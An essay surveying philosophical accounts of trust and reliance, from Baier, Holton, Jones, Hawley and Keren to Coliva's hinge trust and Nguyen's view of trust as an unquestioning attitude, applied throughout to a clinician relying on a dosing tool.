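# Trust as an unquestioning attitude, and what it means for relying on AI

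## How philosophers separated trust from reliance, 1986 to 2014

A clinician choosing a drug dose can enter the patient's weight, age and blood results into a dosing tool, then prescribe the dose it recommends or a different one. This is a decision support tool, a system that gives a recommendation, score or classification to a person who makes the decision. The recommended dose is a consequential output, meaning a machine output on which someone's health, liberty, money or safety depends. Many philosophers would say that a clinician who follows the recommendation only relies on the tool, although in everyday speech we would say she trusts it.

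Relying on a person or thing means acting on the supposition that they will do something. In a 1994 paper, Richard Holton described this as working the supposition into one's plans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adds that a person can do so while doubting that it will happen. A clinician who prescribes the dose a tool recommends is relying on the tool, whether they then watch the patient's blood results anxiously or think no more about it.

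Philosophers have generally taken trust to be reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase. From 1986 to 2014 they argued mainly about what that factor is, and the answer determines what trusting a dosing tool could add to relying on it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has since proposed a form of trust in which people stop asking whether the thing they rely on will do its job. He presents it as a departure from those earlier theories.

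### Baier's distinction and the betrayal test

The modern debate began with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier thought it strange that moral philosophers, who had always been interested in cooperation, had no general account of the morality of trust. Her examples show how broad such an account would have to be. Soldiers who raise a white flag trust the enemy not to fire, and train passengers trust strangers enough to fall asleep among them. People notice this kind of trust, like air, only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

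Baier separates trust from reliance with the example of a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who have nowhere else to go keep buying, so they still rely on the shop, but they no longer trust as they did. They may now be counting on a poisoner's fear of the new security guards, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. Trust, unlike these attitudes, involves relying on another person's good will toward oneself. Baier allows that the two are often mixed, since a customer can count on the shopkeeper's greed and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. On her first definition, a person who trusts accepts that someone else could act toward her with ill will, or with no good will, but does not expect them to.

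She then refines the definition by treating trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B has some discretion over how to look after C, and can go wrong by taking on too much as well as too little. Her example of taking on too much is a babysitter who, meaning well, decides to paint the nursery purple.

For Baier, trust differs from reliance in how people can reasonably react when things go wrong. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the distinction with two versions of one case. In the first, a colleague passes a lecturer's door every day at five minutes before noon,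 and the lecturer starts to use this as the signal to go and teach. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no reasonable complaint. In the second, the colleague has promised to knock on the door as a reminder but forgets, and the lecturer feels betrayed. The lecturer depends on the same person for the same purpose in both versions, so dependence cannot explain the different reactions.

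Later philosophers turned this into a test: a person was trusting if a failure would leave them feeling betrayed, and not only disappointed. By this test, people seem to rely on objects without trusting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock, which disappoints its owner when it breaks but does not betray her. The same would seem to apply to a dosing tool that returns the wrong dose, even though the result could be much worse.

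The test is less secure than its wide use suggests. Baier added "or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a paper on how feeling let down differs from feeling betrayed, objects that most later writers have ignored the phrase. It gives everyday counterexamples, such as a stranger who gives the wrong time to someone who asked for it, or an author who misses a deadline agreed with a journal editor. Each has breached another person's trust, yet a sense of betrayal would be out of place. If the same author sends the promised paper to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed, because their joint enterprise called for loyalty. Pamela Hieronymi, in *The Reasons of Trust* (2008), keeps the test but concedes that it uses "betrayal" in a somewhat technical sense, since in ordinary usage the word exaggerates small breaches. The test is also ambiguous between feeling betrayed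 and being betrayed. *Betraying Trust* (2017) illustrates this with friendship, which makes people ready to feel betrayed and also makes it possible for a friend to actually betray them. Philosophers who appeal to the test usually have only the feeling in mind.

If the test requires betrayal in the full sense, it excludes much ordinary trust between people, so it can hardly show that reliance on a tool never amounts to trust. If being let down is enough, the test needs an explanation of why only a person can let anyone down. Each of the main theories can be read as explaining this by identifying what the truster wrongly supposed about the other person.

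### What the truster ascribes to the other person

Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by defining it as reliance on another person's good will. Nguyen reports a counterexample from Onora O'Neill, in which a patient trusts a doctor simply for being professional and neither has nor needs a view about whether the doctor wishes her well. Holton argued that relying on good will is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will to get her money but does not trust her.

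One way to save the theory is to read "good will" broadly, as Karen Jones did in 1996. She let it cover conscientiousness and benevolence as well as friendly feeling, which would include O'Neill's doctor. For Jones, trust was an attitude of optimism that the other person's good will and competence would extend to the matter at hand, together with an expectation that the trusted person would be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that someone was counting on her. She added this expectation to account for unwelcome trust, since a person who resents being trusted by a mere acquaintance objects to being counted on rather than to the acquaintance's high opinion of her good will.

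Jones later dropped good will from this account. In 2012 she argued that a narrow reading of good will left out too many cases, while a broad one made it "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive. She kept the idea behind the added expectation. On her later view, a trustworthy person is competent and treats someone's counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. Philosophers call this a responsiveness theory.

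In Paul Faulkner's 2007 account, the truster knowingly depends on another person to do something, and expects that person's knowledge of the dependence to motivate them to do it. In the lecturer's case, the colleague was supposed to knock because he knew that the lecturer was waiting for it. Philip Nickel, in *Trust and Testimony* (2012), denied that trust requires this kind of responsiveness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Faulkner also described a thinner kind, predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that the other will take care of things. When predictive trust fails, the truster is only disappointed. This description doesn't obviously rule out trust in a dosing tool, though it adds little to relying on something one believes to be reliable.

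In 2014, Hawley thought the search for the right motive was a mistake. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Why they meet it does not matter. In her example, a man misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, and a colleague eats the leftovers. She relies on him without trusting him. If the two enjoy eating together, though, he might describe his plans for the next day's lunch, and she might say how much she is looking forward to it. To the extent that this commits him, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if he brings nothing. A shelf has no commitments, so Hawley thinks it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed when one gives way under a vase.

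Her account handles O'Neill's doctor more easily than Baier's does, because a doctor takes on commitments with the job and can honour them without any warmth toward the patient. It also gives a definite reason for leaving out the dosing tool, which has made no commitments, though the company that sold it may have.

Holton's own proposal makes the fewest demands on the other person's state of mind. He drew on P. F. Strawson, who used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude and other attitudes that people hold toward those they regard as responsible for their actions. Holton called the standpoint from which these attitudes are appropriate the participant stance, and he defined trust as reliance from that stance. A truster is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails and grateful if they come through. The trickster has no such readiness. If his victim keeps her money,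 she spoils his plan, but he cannot complain that she betrayed him. Holton also held that people can decide to trust without believing that the other person will come through, as in the drama exercise of falling backwards into a group's arms. Hieronymi disagrees, and holds that someone who acts despite real doubt does not fully trust.

Some theorists never accepted the separation. On what Jones called risk-assessment views, people trust someone whenever they rely on them because they judge the risk to be low. These views were written with people in mind, but a clinician who has seen a tool's error rates could meet the same condition. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, is that they give no way to distinguish trust from mere reliance. That objection is strong only for someone who already finds the examples of Baier's shop and the lecturer's colleague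 convincing.

Kelsall also challenges the idea that trust includes reliance, keeping Hawley's commitment but replacing actual reliance with the belief that if I were to rely on this person to keep the commitment, they would keep it. Thomas Simpson, in *The Value of Trust* (2023), doubts that all these theories describe one attitude. He argues that people stretch a root notion of trust to fit new uses, so there are several forms of trust and the search for a single attitude is misguided. If he is right, the counterexamples above count against each theory's claim to cover all trust, but each theory may still describe something real.

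### Two shared assumptions

Nguyen thinks these theories have two features in common, despite their disagreements. They treat trust as a judgement or stance that plays an active part in a person's deliberation about what to do or believe. They also treat trust as an attitude of one agent toward another. Theories with this second feature are agent-directed accounts, because the truster ascribes a mental state, such as good will, responsiveness or a commitment, to the one she trusts.

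The first claim needs qualifying in Baier's case. She wrote that trust can be unconscious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* lists this among the points that philosophers of trust do not dispute. She also required that a theory of trust make room for infants, who cannot weigh anybody's motives. She compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, and many later writers agree that a person who monitors someone closely enough has to that extent stopped trusting them. So the idea that trust and checking conflict was present from the start. In these theories, though, an attitude still counts as trust because of what the truster supposes about the other person, and the lack of checking follows from that.

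The second claim is more secure, and Jones stated it in 1996. She reasoned that only things with wills can have good wills, so "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." She wanted "will" read broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. Because she also allowed for artificial agents, a machine that counted as an agent could be trusted on her view. Whether any AI system counts as one is a separate dispute, but a dosing tool that computes a number from a patient's weight and blood results is clearly machinery.

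On these accounts, trust is reliance plus a further attitude. A tool has nothing for that attitude to be about, so trusting it adds nothing to relying on it. A clinician who says that she trusts the tool is either speaking loosely or thinking of the people who built it and the hospital that chose it. Jones thought that firms could be trusted, but Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, which would include the hospital. *Trusting groups* (Matthew Bennett, 2023) explains that she was sceptical mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups.

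Of the two clinicians from the beginning, one prescribes the recommended dose and worries about it, while the other prescribes it and thinks no more about it. Agent-directed accounts do not distinguish between them, since both rely on the tool and neither trusts it. But the first clinician is still asking whether the dose is right, so she is more likely to notice if it is wrong.

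## Accounts on which trusting or believing closes a question

The two clinicians differ in whether they still regard the dose as an open question. This kind of difference is central to several philosophers' accounts of belief or trust, though they disagree about what closes the question and what should reopen it.

### Asking about what one already believes

Belief is an attitude toward a proposition, such as that the right dose is 40 milligrams. Jane Friedman's *Question-Directed Attitudes* (2013) argues that wondering, being curious and suspending judgement are instead attitudes toward questions, such as what the right dose is. Someone with one of these attitudes treats the question as open. Working through a question doesn't require such an attitude, since a pharmacist who already knows the dose can go through the calculation for a trainee without wondering what the dose is.

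In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), Friedman proposed that a person ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. It would be odd for a clinician to say that the dose is 40 milligrams but she wonders what it is. On this view, belief itself closes the question, and the clinician has to suspend her belief before she can properly reopen the question. Holton and Michael Bratman have described intentions similarly, as normally ending deliberation about what to do.

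Double-checking seems to be a counterexample. A clinician works out the dose, believes her answer, and works it out again because an overdose could kill the patient. Elise Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* (2022) that people can reasonably double-check something they already know. A second check can give them more than knowledge, such as greater certainty or a belief better able to survive later doubts. Arianna Falbo, in *Inquiry and Confirmation* (2021), rejects the ban on inquiring into what one believes, because people can reasonably look for confirmation of an answer they already accept.

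A defender of Friedman could say that the clinician stops believing her answer while she checks it. That is hard to accept, because she would probably still say 40 milligrams without hesitating if a nurse asked her for the dose. A defender could also say that she is now asking a different question, such as whether she made an arithmetic mistake. But she cares about the mistake only because it would make the dose wrong. Woodard and Falbo seem to have the stronger argument, which means that believing a recommendation is not enough to stop someone from checking it.

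### Keren on reasons not to take precautions

In *Trust and Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren agrees that a person can believe something and still take every precaution against being wrong, perhaps because the stakes are high. He argues that trust rules out such precautions. If a shop owner leaves an employee alone with a full till and switches on a security camera to watch him, she may believe that he is honest, but she does not trust him not to steal.

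To explain this, Keren borrows an idea from Joseph Raz's theory of authority. An officer's order gives a soldier a reason to do something and a reason not to act on some of the other reasons that would normally guide him. Raz called the second kind of reason preemptive. Keren thinks that people who trust respond to preemptive reasons against taking precautions. When someone relies on another person for information, the main precaution is to weigh the other evidence, so taking a person's word involves having a reason not to weigh it.

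Suppose a woman collects money for a food bank and tells her friend Daniel that she handed over all of it. Daniel has seen the food bank's newsletter, which thanks her for a smaller sum than she collected. If he treats her statement only as evidence, he weighs it against the newsletter and may end up unsure. If he trusts her, he still counts her statement as evidence, but he also takes it as a reason to disregard the newsletter. He doesn't have to explain the smaller sum, for example as a misprint.

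If the friend had only shown Daniel a receipt, she could reasonably have told him afterwards that he should have considered the newsletter before making up his mind. But once she has asked him to take her word for it, she can't make that criticism without withdrawing her request. Keren uses a similar pair of speakers to argue that an invitation to trust offers more than evidence.

Daniel has closed the question of whether the money arrived because he believes his friend is trustworthy. Keren insists on this belief because someone can have a reason not to check without it. In one example, a captain orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a private. The sergeant now has a preemptive reason not to take precautions, but he may not trust the private at all. Since Daniel's reason not to check rests on his belief, he should reopen the question if he comes to doubt his friend's honesty or competence.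 Keren adds that trust comes in degrees and that someone who trusts only partly stays responsive to some counter-evidence, but he gives no general rule for how much evidence should be enough.

A person's reason for checking or not checking also matters. If the shop owner is so nervous about her new employee that she forgets to turn on the camera, she is not leaving him unmonitored out of trust. If she turns it on only to make a training video, he cannot complain that she distrusts him. Likewise, if a clinician would like to check a dose but has no time, leaving it unchecked does not show that she trusts the tool.

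Keren thinks his account explains two facts that earlier writers treated separately. People who trust a friend tend to disbelieve accusations against her, yet their trust often fails to survive close inspection of its grounds. Jones had explained the resistance to evidence by comparing trust to an emotion. But emotions usually survive inspection, and people do not normally cite them as grounds for ignoring evidence. Someone afraid of a small dog may have forgotten their many harmless meetings, but once reminded of them, he won't cite his fear as a reason to disregard them. But a parent who hears her child crying may say that she can trust the babysitter and so needn't think about it. For Keren, weighing an accusation and re-examining the grounds for trust are both precautions, so a person who trusts has a reason to avoid both.

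Keren's account also explains why agreement does not always add support. Two doctors who examine a patient separately can use each other's diagnosis as a check. But they cannot both knowingly base their diagnoses on each other's word, because each would have set aside the evidence that the other was depending on. Keren argues that other theories of trust can explain this only if they include preemption.

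The main objection to the belief requirement comes from cases of therapeutic trust, in which people trust someone to make her more trustworthy. Parents might leave a teenage daughter in charge of the house, despite her past failures, because they hope she will act responsibly. Keren replies that such parents either believe in her to some degree or are only acting as if they trust her. He describes a wife who has come to feel optimistic about her faithful husband and behaves accordingly, but still has grave doubts about him. If he found out about her doubts, he could rightly complain that she did not trust him. This example shows that grave doubt is incompatible with trust, but not that trust requires belief, because the parents could have no settled view of their daughter.

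It can still be reasonable to set evidence aside. Keren points out that trusting a speaker makes a person's belief less sensitive to his own evidence but more sensitive to the speaker's. This is an improvement when the speaker has better evidence or is better at judging it, so an expert's word displaces more of the hearer's own evidence than the word of someone who merely had a better view. Although this argument depends on competence, Keren's theory is agent-directed and leaves out even an accurate dosing tool. He understands trustworthiness as competence together with good will and responsiveness to the truster's dependence.

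### Buchak on faith

Keren's truster keeps some counter-evidence out of consideration, whereas a person with faith, on Lara Buchak's account, can take it fully into account and still carry on. In *Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?* (2012), Buchak described faith in a claim as a willingness to act on it without first looking for further evidence. In *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-Evidence* (2017), she added that people with faith keep to their commitment when evidence against the claim turns up. For example, a scientist some years into a risky project may become less confident after a failed experiment but continue anyway.

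The scientist's commitment closes the question of whether to go on but leaves open whether her hypothesis is true. Buchak thinks this can be rational because people would otherwise abandon long and risky projects at the first setback. She thinks it is rational only if the person starts with strong evidence and any further evidence they might find is unlikely to settle the matter, so a decisive refutation would be a reason to stop. Faith of this kind leaves room for worry, so a hospital could keep its faith in a new tool through a run of bad results while its staff questioned each result.

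### Hinge trust

Keren holds that beliefs based on trust must ultimately be justified by beliefs that are not, since otherwise there would be a regress. In *Hinge trust* (2025), Annalisa Coliva argues nearly the reverse, that people could not form any justified beliefs unless they first trusted something. She develops the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, notebooks he wrote between 1949 and 1951.

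Wittgenstein was interested in propositions that look like ordinary statements of fact but that people do not normally investigate, such as that the earth has existed for a very long time. A geologist takes this for granted when she dates a rock. If she doubted it, nothing she found in the rock could count as evidence about the distant past. Wittgenstein compared such propositions to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." They close a question because they are preconditions of reasoning, so evidence neither supports them nor counts against them in the usual way. Coliva gives the analogy of someone who buys two apples and three pears, finds only four pieces of fruit in the bag, and does not conclude that two and three make four.

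Coliva calls the attitude that people have toward hinges "hinge trust", although she means it as an account of trust in general, not of a special variety. She describes it as a basic stance of openness and reliance, in which people act and take in information without questioning the source or what it gives them. They can take this stance toward other people, their own senses and memory, their surroundings, and textbooks and other artefacts. She mentions Google Maps, which people trust with only a rough idea of how it works.

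Coliva's argument that trust comes first is partly about how people learn. A child cannot check whether adults are honest and competent before learning from them, because checking requires a language and methods of inquiry that the child acquires by believing adults. People can assess their sources later, using what those sources taught them. She adds that humans would have died out if our ancestors had waited for enough evidence before trusting one another.

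Coliva and Keren disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Keren explains what justifies a belief that someone holds on another person's word, while Coliva explains how anyone becomes able to justify beliefs at all. She accepts that adults often investigate a source before trusting it. They do disagree about infants, who on her view trust their parents completely without any reason-based beliefs about their parents' trustworthiness.

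If trust is this basic, Coliva argues, philosophers should stop analysing it as reliance plus something else. Her "trust-first" approach is modelled on Timothy Williamson's, which treats knowledge as basic and uses it to explain other notions. On her view, trust requires neither good will nor commitment, though these help to explain what it is to be a loyal friend or to keep one's word. She also rejects the betrayal test. If she trusted her daughter to boil water for pasta before guests arrived and the daughter forgot, it would be strange to feel betrayed when dinner was only ten minutes late. A demanding parent, meanwhile, may feel betrayed by a child's poor marks without having trusted the child to get good ones. The pasta example is weaker if we keep Baier's phrase "or at least let down", since a parent could feel mildly let down about the water.

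Some hinges can later be questioned. Coliva distinguishes hinges that all empirical inquiry presupposes, such as that there are physical objects, from hinges that only some inquiries presuppose. Wittgenstein himself was certain that nobody had ever been on the Moon. Galileo inherited the certainty that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, then found reasons to treat it as a hypothesis and finally to give it up.

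Everyday trust is easier to lose. For Coliva, trust is the default, and distrust becomes reasonable when someone or something has violated that trust repeatedly or badly. How much a failure counts against trust depends on the circumstances. A person has reason to distrust her eyesight if it fails in good light, but not if it fails in a dark room. Likewise, people have more reason to stop trusting an expert who is wrong about his own subject than one who is wrong about something else.

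### Objections to hinge trust

Hinges may be too unusual to tell us much about ordinary trust. Being wrong about one would throw a person's thinking into disorder, whereas most breaches of trust do far less damage. Coliva replies that giving up the certainty about the Moon disrupted nobody's thinking, while people can take years to recover from a spouse's betrayal or a severe earthquake. Her examples show that the amount of damage does not separate hinges from other things people trust, but not that people have the same attitude to both.

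One apparent difference is that people often decide whether to trust a colleague, but nobody decides to trust that there are physical objects. Coliva says that the decision is part of the act of trusting, and that the stance that follows is the same in both cases. A second apparent difference is that someone who trusts a colleague can usually admit that the colleague might fail, while people do not ordinarily admit that they might have no hands. Coliva acknowledges that Duncan Pritchard rejects the view that trust is our attitude to hinges, and answers that he relies mostly on a conception of trust from Crispin Wright or from moral philosophy.

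Wright agrees that people trust hinges, but he thinks that trusting involves a risk and that people need some warrant for taking it. He calls this warrant, which does not depend on evidence, an entitlement. Ohlhorst, in *Trust Responsibly*, objects that people could then be entitled to any hinge in the right circumstances, and proposes that entitlement should also require epistemic virtue, meaning good habits of thought. Coliva avoids the problem by arguing that hinge trust involves dependence but no risk, and so needs no warrant. This is hard to reconcile with her statement elsewhere in the paper that trust, by its nature, exposes people to being let down.

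Coliva has a better answer to the charge that trusting by default is gullible. She defines gullibility as culpably ignoring or playing down signs that a source is untrustworthy. Young children are not gullible in this sense, because they have no alternative to trusting and cannot yet judge such signs well. Adults can trust by default and still respond to warning signs, an ability that other writers call epistemic vigilance.

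Coliva makes a larger exception when the stakes are high. Parents hiring a babysitter for a one-year-old may have no reason to distrust the applicant, but it is still sensible to check her references first. Coliva accepts that they should begin by neither trusting nor distrusting the babysitter, and that they can come to rely on her without question once the checks are complete. Coliva calls their reasons for waiting prudential, because they concern the harm a mistake could do and not evidence about the babysitter. Disagreement among experts can also justify a neutral position, though there the reasons are epistemic. A hospital choosing a dosing tool, where a wrong output could kill someone, is more like these parents than like the child learning from adults. So a hospital that accepted Coliva's whole theory could still test the tool before letting clinicians trust it.

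Coliva regards Nguyen's account of trust as very similar to Wittgenstein's, but she disputes Nguyen's distinction between relying on an object and trusting it. Suppose a driver has to take a car they know is faulty because there is no other way to get somewhere. In Nguyen's terms, the driver relies on the car without trusting it. Coliva says the driver does neither, and only uses the car while knowingly taking a risk. Much of the disagreement is over the word "rely", which Coliva uses more narrowly than most of the philosophers she is arguing with. On both descriptions, the driver doesn't trust the car and sets off still wondering whether it will get there.

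## Nguyen's definition of trust as an unquestioning attitude

People walking on pavement usually don't think about the ground. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they look before each step and test the ground before putting their full weight on it. They rely on the ground in both places, but Nguyen thinks they trust it only on the pavement, where they have stopped asking whether it will hold.

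Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside the form that agent-directed accounts describe, not as a replacement for it. The two often occur together, as when someone stops questioning a friend's advice because she believes the friend means well. They can also occur separately, since people can trust a pavement unquestioningly without ascribing good will to it. His claim is weaker than Coliva's, who thinks that trust just is an unquestioning stance. Nguyen is confident that this form of trust exists, but he calls his detailed account a first attempt and is much less sure of the particulars.

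The paper appeared in *Oxford Studies in Epistemology Volume 7* (2022). Philosophers cite it as either 2022 or 2023, probably because the British hardback came out on 15 December 2022 and a library catalogue lists the e-book as 2023.

### Two definitions and two dispositions

Nguyen's general definition of trusting X to P is having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". X can be a person, an object or a part of one's own body, and P is whatever one trusts X to do. For example, a climber might trust a rope to hold her weight. The definition does not require good will or commitment, so it can apply to a rope as well as to a person.

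Nguyen gives a separate definition for sources of information. Trusting X as a source in some domain Z means having "an attitude of not questioning X's deliverances concerning Z". A deliverance is any content that a source provides, such as a friend's statement, a memory, the time on a watch or a list of search results. The dose that a dosing tool recommends is also a deliverance, so a clinician trusts the tool in this sense if she has an attitude of not questioning its doses. The domain matters because people who say they trust their doctor normally mean about medicine, not about modal logic or jazz. Likewise, a clinician might trust a tool's doses for adults but not for newborns.

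The attitude consists of two dispositions, or tendencies that a person keeps even when she is not acting on them. The first is to accept immediately that X will P, and the second is to deflect questions about that acceptance.

Two examples show why the account needs both immediate acceptance and the deflection of questions. A clinician might enter every dose a tool recommends without checking it, but start checking as soon as a colleague looked doubtful. She accepts the doses immediately but doesn't deflect questions about them, so she doesn't yet trust the tool. A man who suspects his wife of an affair, and cannot bear to find out, might deflect every question about where she has been. He doesn't accept that she is faithful, so he doesn't trust her either.

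Someone with both dispositions does not start deliberating about whether X will P. This differs from deliberating and reaching a favourable answer, and from deliberating while giving less weight to bad news. On Keren's account, a person who trusts has a reason not to weigh contrary evidence, whereas on Nguyen's they are disposed not to start weighing anything, and may have no reason for that disposition. Nguyen draws a similar contrast with Buchak, whose account of faith is about how people treat counter-evidence when they deliberate, while his is about people who have suspended deliberation.

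### Intentions and resolutions as the model

Nguyen takes this structure from work on intention and willpower, starting with Bratman's account of intentions. Suppose someone is deciding where to have dinner, and considers what she feels like eating and how much money she has in the bank. Once she has formed an intention to go to Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles, she doesn't reconsider whenever her appetite or bank balance changes slightly. She would reconsider if Roscoe's caught fire or she came down with violent stomach flu.

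When evening comes, she acts on the intention without weighing it against everything else again. This works only if the intention is stable, meaning that it takes a stronger reason to reopen the decision than it would have taken to influence it in the first place. Bratman thinks people need this stability to make plans, both alone and with others. It also keeps them from spending their limited time and attention on the same decision all day.

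An ordinary intention may be too weak when people expect to be tempted, so Holton's account of willpower adds resolutions. A resolution pairs an intention to do something with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. A smoker who resolves to quit intends to stop smoking, and also intends not to let a craving at a party change her mind. If she starts to reconsider at the party, she has already broken the resolution, even if she ends up refusing the cigarette. Holton explains that a resolution is supposed to be a fixed point that she and others can plan around, and it stops being one as soon as she reconsiders it.

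Nguyen replaces Holton's two intentions with two dispositions. He thinks trust serves a similar purpose to a resolution but is not a kind of resolution. A person who makes a resolution treats something about her own conduct as settled, while a person who trusts treats something outside her as settled, such as the strength of a rope or the accuracy of a calendar. People do both because someone who questioned every step, every memory and every clock would have no attention left for anything else.

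The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Holton's resolutions protect people from temptation, which usually gives them poor reasons to change their minds. Trust, as Nguyen describes it, also makes people resist new evidence, and some evidence, such as a frayed rope, is a good reason to reconsider. Nguyen has to answer that most new evidence is too weak to be worth weighing, and that people still respond to strong evidence. That seems right for pavements and calendars. But although our limited attention means we must leave some questions closed, it doesn't determine which ones.

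### What a trusting person can still question

The attitude is defeasible, but overturning it takes a significantly stronger reason than one that would merely count against believing that X will P. Nguyen gives the example of a friend whom he trusts on all film trivia. When he finds good evidence that she has made a mistake about the casting of Yasujirō Ozu's *Late Spring*, he questions what she says about that film but still accepts everything else she says about films. His trust survives because the general disposition survives. He would lose it only if any sort of consideration could make him question any of her claims.

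By the same reasoning, a clinician who checks a dose because it is ten times the usual size, then accepts the next patient's dose as readily as before, still trusts the tool. Trust also comes in degrees, because dispositions can be stronger or weaker. Nguyen does not say how strong a reason someone should have before reopening the question. Two people could trust the same tool to the same degree, and one of them could still require too strong or too weak a reason to question it.

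People who trust something can also question its reliability in general. Esi, another of Nguyen's examples, researches how memory fails and accepts that her own is fallible. She still trusts it so long as she acts without question on particular memories, such as what she had for breakfast or when her doctor's appointment is. Philosophers can likewise doubt whether anyone is justified in believing their senses and still trust their own when they step out of the way of a car. They would distrust their senses only if they began to wonder whether this apparent car was really a car.

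Nguyen concedes that general questions may lead to particular ones, and this could easily happen to Esi. Suppose her research finds that people are bad at remembering who said what in a meeting. If she takes that result seriously, she will almost certainly think of it sometimes when she remembers her own meetings. She can keep trusting her memory of breakfast, but only because her research has given her no special reason to doubt it.

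### Coming to trust

The definition describes the attitude of trusting but doesn't specify how someone comes to have it. A climber may inspect a rope, recall how often it has held her, and decide on that basis to trust it. According to Nguyen, she has then decided to stop questioning it. So trust can rest on careful deliberation, even though it rules out further deliberation while it lasts.

A person can also trust without having reasons to. Nguyen's toddler, for example, has always eaten whatever his father hands him. Baier insisted that a theory of trust must account for infants, and a toddler's trust is hard to explain as a judgement about his father's commitments or benevolence. Nguyen thinks the toddler's trust consists in accepting the food without question.

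However, the toddler may not have both dispositions the account requires. He accepts the food immediately, but a child too young to wonder whether food is safe has no questions to deflect. He fits the short definition better than the two-part structure behind it. Nguyen could say that the deflecting disposition takes a simpler form in small children, perhaps a readiness to keep eating from a parent's hand after one nasty mouthful.

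Adults often have the opposite difficulty of being unable to trust something they have every reason to trust. A beginning climber may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and have chosen a belayer (the person who manages the other end of the rope) she has every reason to trust. Halfway up the wall, she starts to worry about both. She is relying on them to save her life, but she doesn't yet fully trust them.

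Nguyen describes a remedy from the climbing teacher Arno Ilgner, which is to practise falling. The climber goes a little above her last anchor point and jumps off, over and over, until she is bored. Then she does the same from slightly higher. Eventually being caught by the rope becomes ordinary, and she can give her attention to the climb.

The falls stop the climber from asking whether the rope will hold. Extra evidence doesn't explain this change, because she already had good evidence that the rope would hold, and by the hundredth fall she is learning very little about ropes. The exercise therefore supports Nguyen's view that having reasons to trust is different from trusting. He credits Judith Baker with noticing in 1987 that trust can be slow to follow reasons. His own explanation borrows from Jones, who argued in 1996 that trust is an attitude and not a set of reasons. But Jones's attitude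 was optimism about someone's good will and competence, so it doesn't fit trust in a rope, which has no good will.

The last of these cases comes from Nguyen's own life. On a narrow country highway, another driver lost control, swerved across the road and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and he says he would have given the same estimate of the average driver's good will and responsiveness. But he could no longer drive without suspicion. He concludes that he had lost an unquestioning state of mind, which he had not noticed until it was gone.

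This is good evidence that trust in other drivers is not only a judgement about their motives, but it is weaker evidence against agent-directed accounts as a whole. Nguyen mentions good will and responsiveness but not competence, and a crash caused by someone losing control could well make a person think less of other people's driving. Jones could also say that the crash destroyed his optimism without changing his judgements, since her 1996 theory was designed to allow for feelings that do not follow a person's judgements.

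### Trust, distrust and non-trust

Hawley pointed out that people either rely on something or don't, but they can trust someone, distrust them, or do neither. A person might distrust a colleague, for example, but neither trust nor distrust a stranger she has never had reason to think about. Hawley called this neutral state non-trust and thought that any theory of trust should explain all three states.

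Nguyen's account distinguishes trust, distrust and a neutral state by a person's tendency to question things. Someone who trusts something tends not to question it, while someone who distrusts it actively questions it. In the neutral state, she has no settled tendency and responds to whatever comes up. Nguyen says he trusts pavements and highways, distrusts swampy or icy ground, and neither trusts nor distrusts grassy plains and the average hiking path. One uneven paving stone would not make him question the pavement. On a hiking path, he may walk for some time without thinking about his feet, but he starts to pay attention as soon as the path gets bumpy.

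So nobody can tell from a stretch of smooth walking whether a hiker trusts the path. Similarly, a clinician who has accepted fifty doses in a row without checking any may trust the tool, or she may have seen nothing odd so far. The difference would show only when a slightly unusual dose appeared, because a clinician in the neutral state would check it and one who trusted the tool probably would not.

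Applying all three states to objects is an advantage, because people need a way to describe suspicion of a machine. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) lists four things a concept of trust should do, one of which is to account for distrust. He warns that agent-centred accounts limit our ability to distrust things that are not agents. If trusting a dosing tool makes no sense because the tool has no good will or commitments, it is hard to see how distrusting it could. We could then describe a clinician who questions every dose only as declining to rely on the tool, or as relying on it reluctantly.

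However, Nguyen's description of distrust seems too narrow. Most people would say that someone who deletes every message from a known swindler without reading it distrusts him completely. Yet she isn't questioning the messages, because she has already made up her mind about them. She also doesn't accept them, and she isn't in an open, neutral state. The account could include her if distrust covered a settled disposition to reject what a source says as well as a disposition to question it.

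### The trust fall

The best-known objection to the account comes from Holton's drama exercise, in which someone decides to trust a group to catch her while still doubting that they will. Nguyen accepts that this would be a serious problem for his account if it were a typical case of trust, because the faller is full of questions as she decides whether to fall.

Nguyen replies that the trust fall is not a typical case of trust. Groups do the exercise because their members do not yet trust one another and want to learn to. The faller resembles a novice climber who tests the rope gingerly and keeps telling herself to trust it. An experienced climber, who does trust her rope, gives it no thought and concentrates on the climb. Nguyen supports this with Simpson's suggestion that everyday trust is so common that people mention it only when something threatens it. If so, the examples that come to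 mind most easily will tend to be unusual ones.

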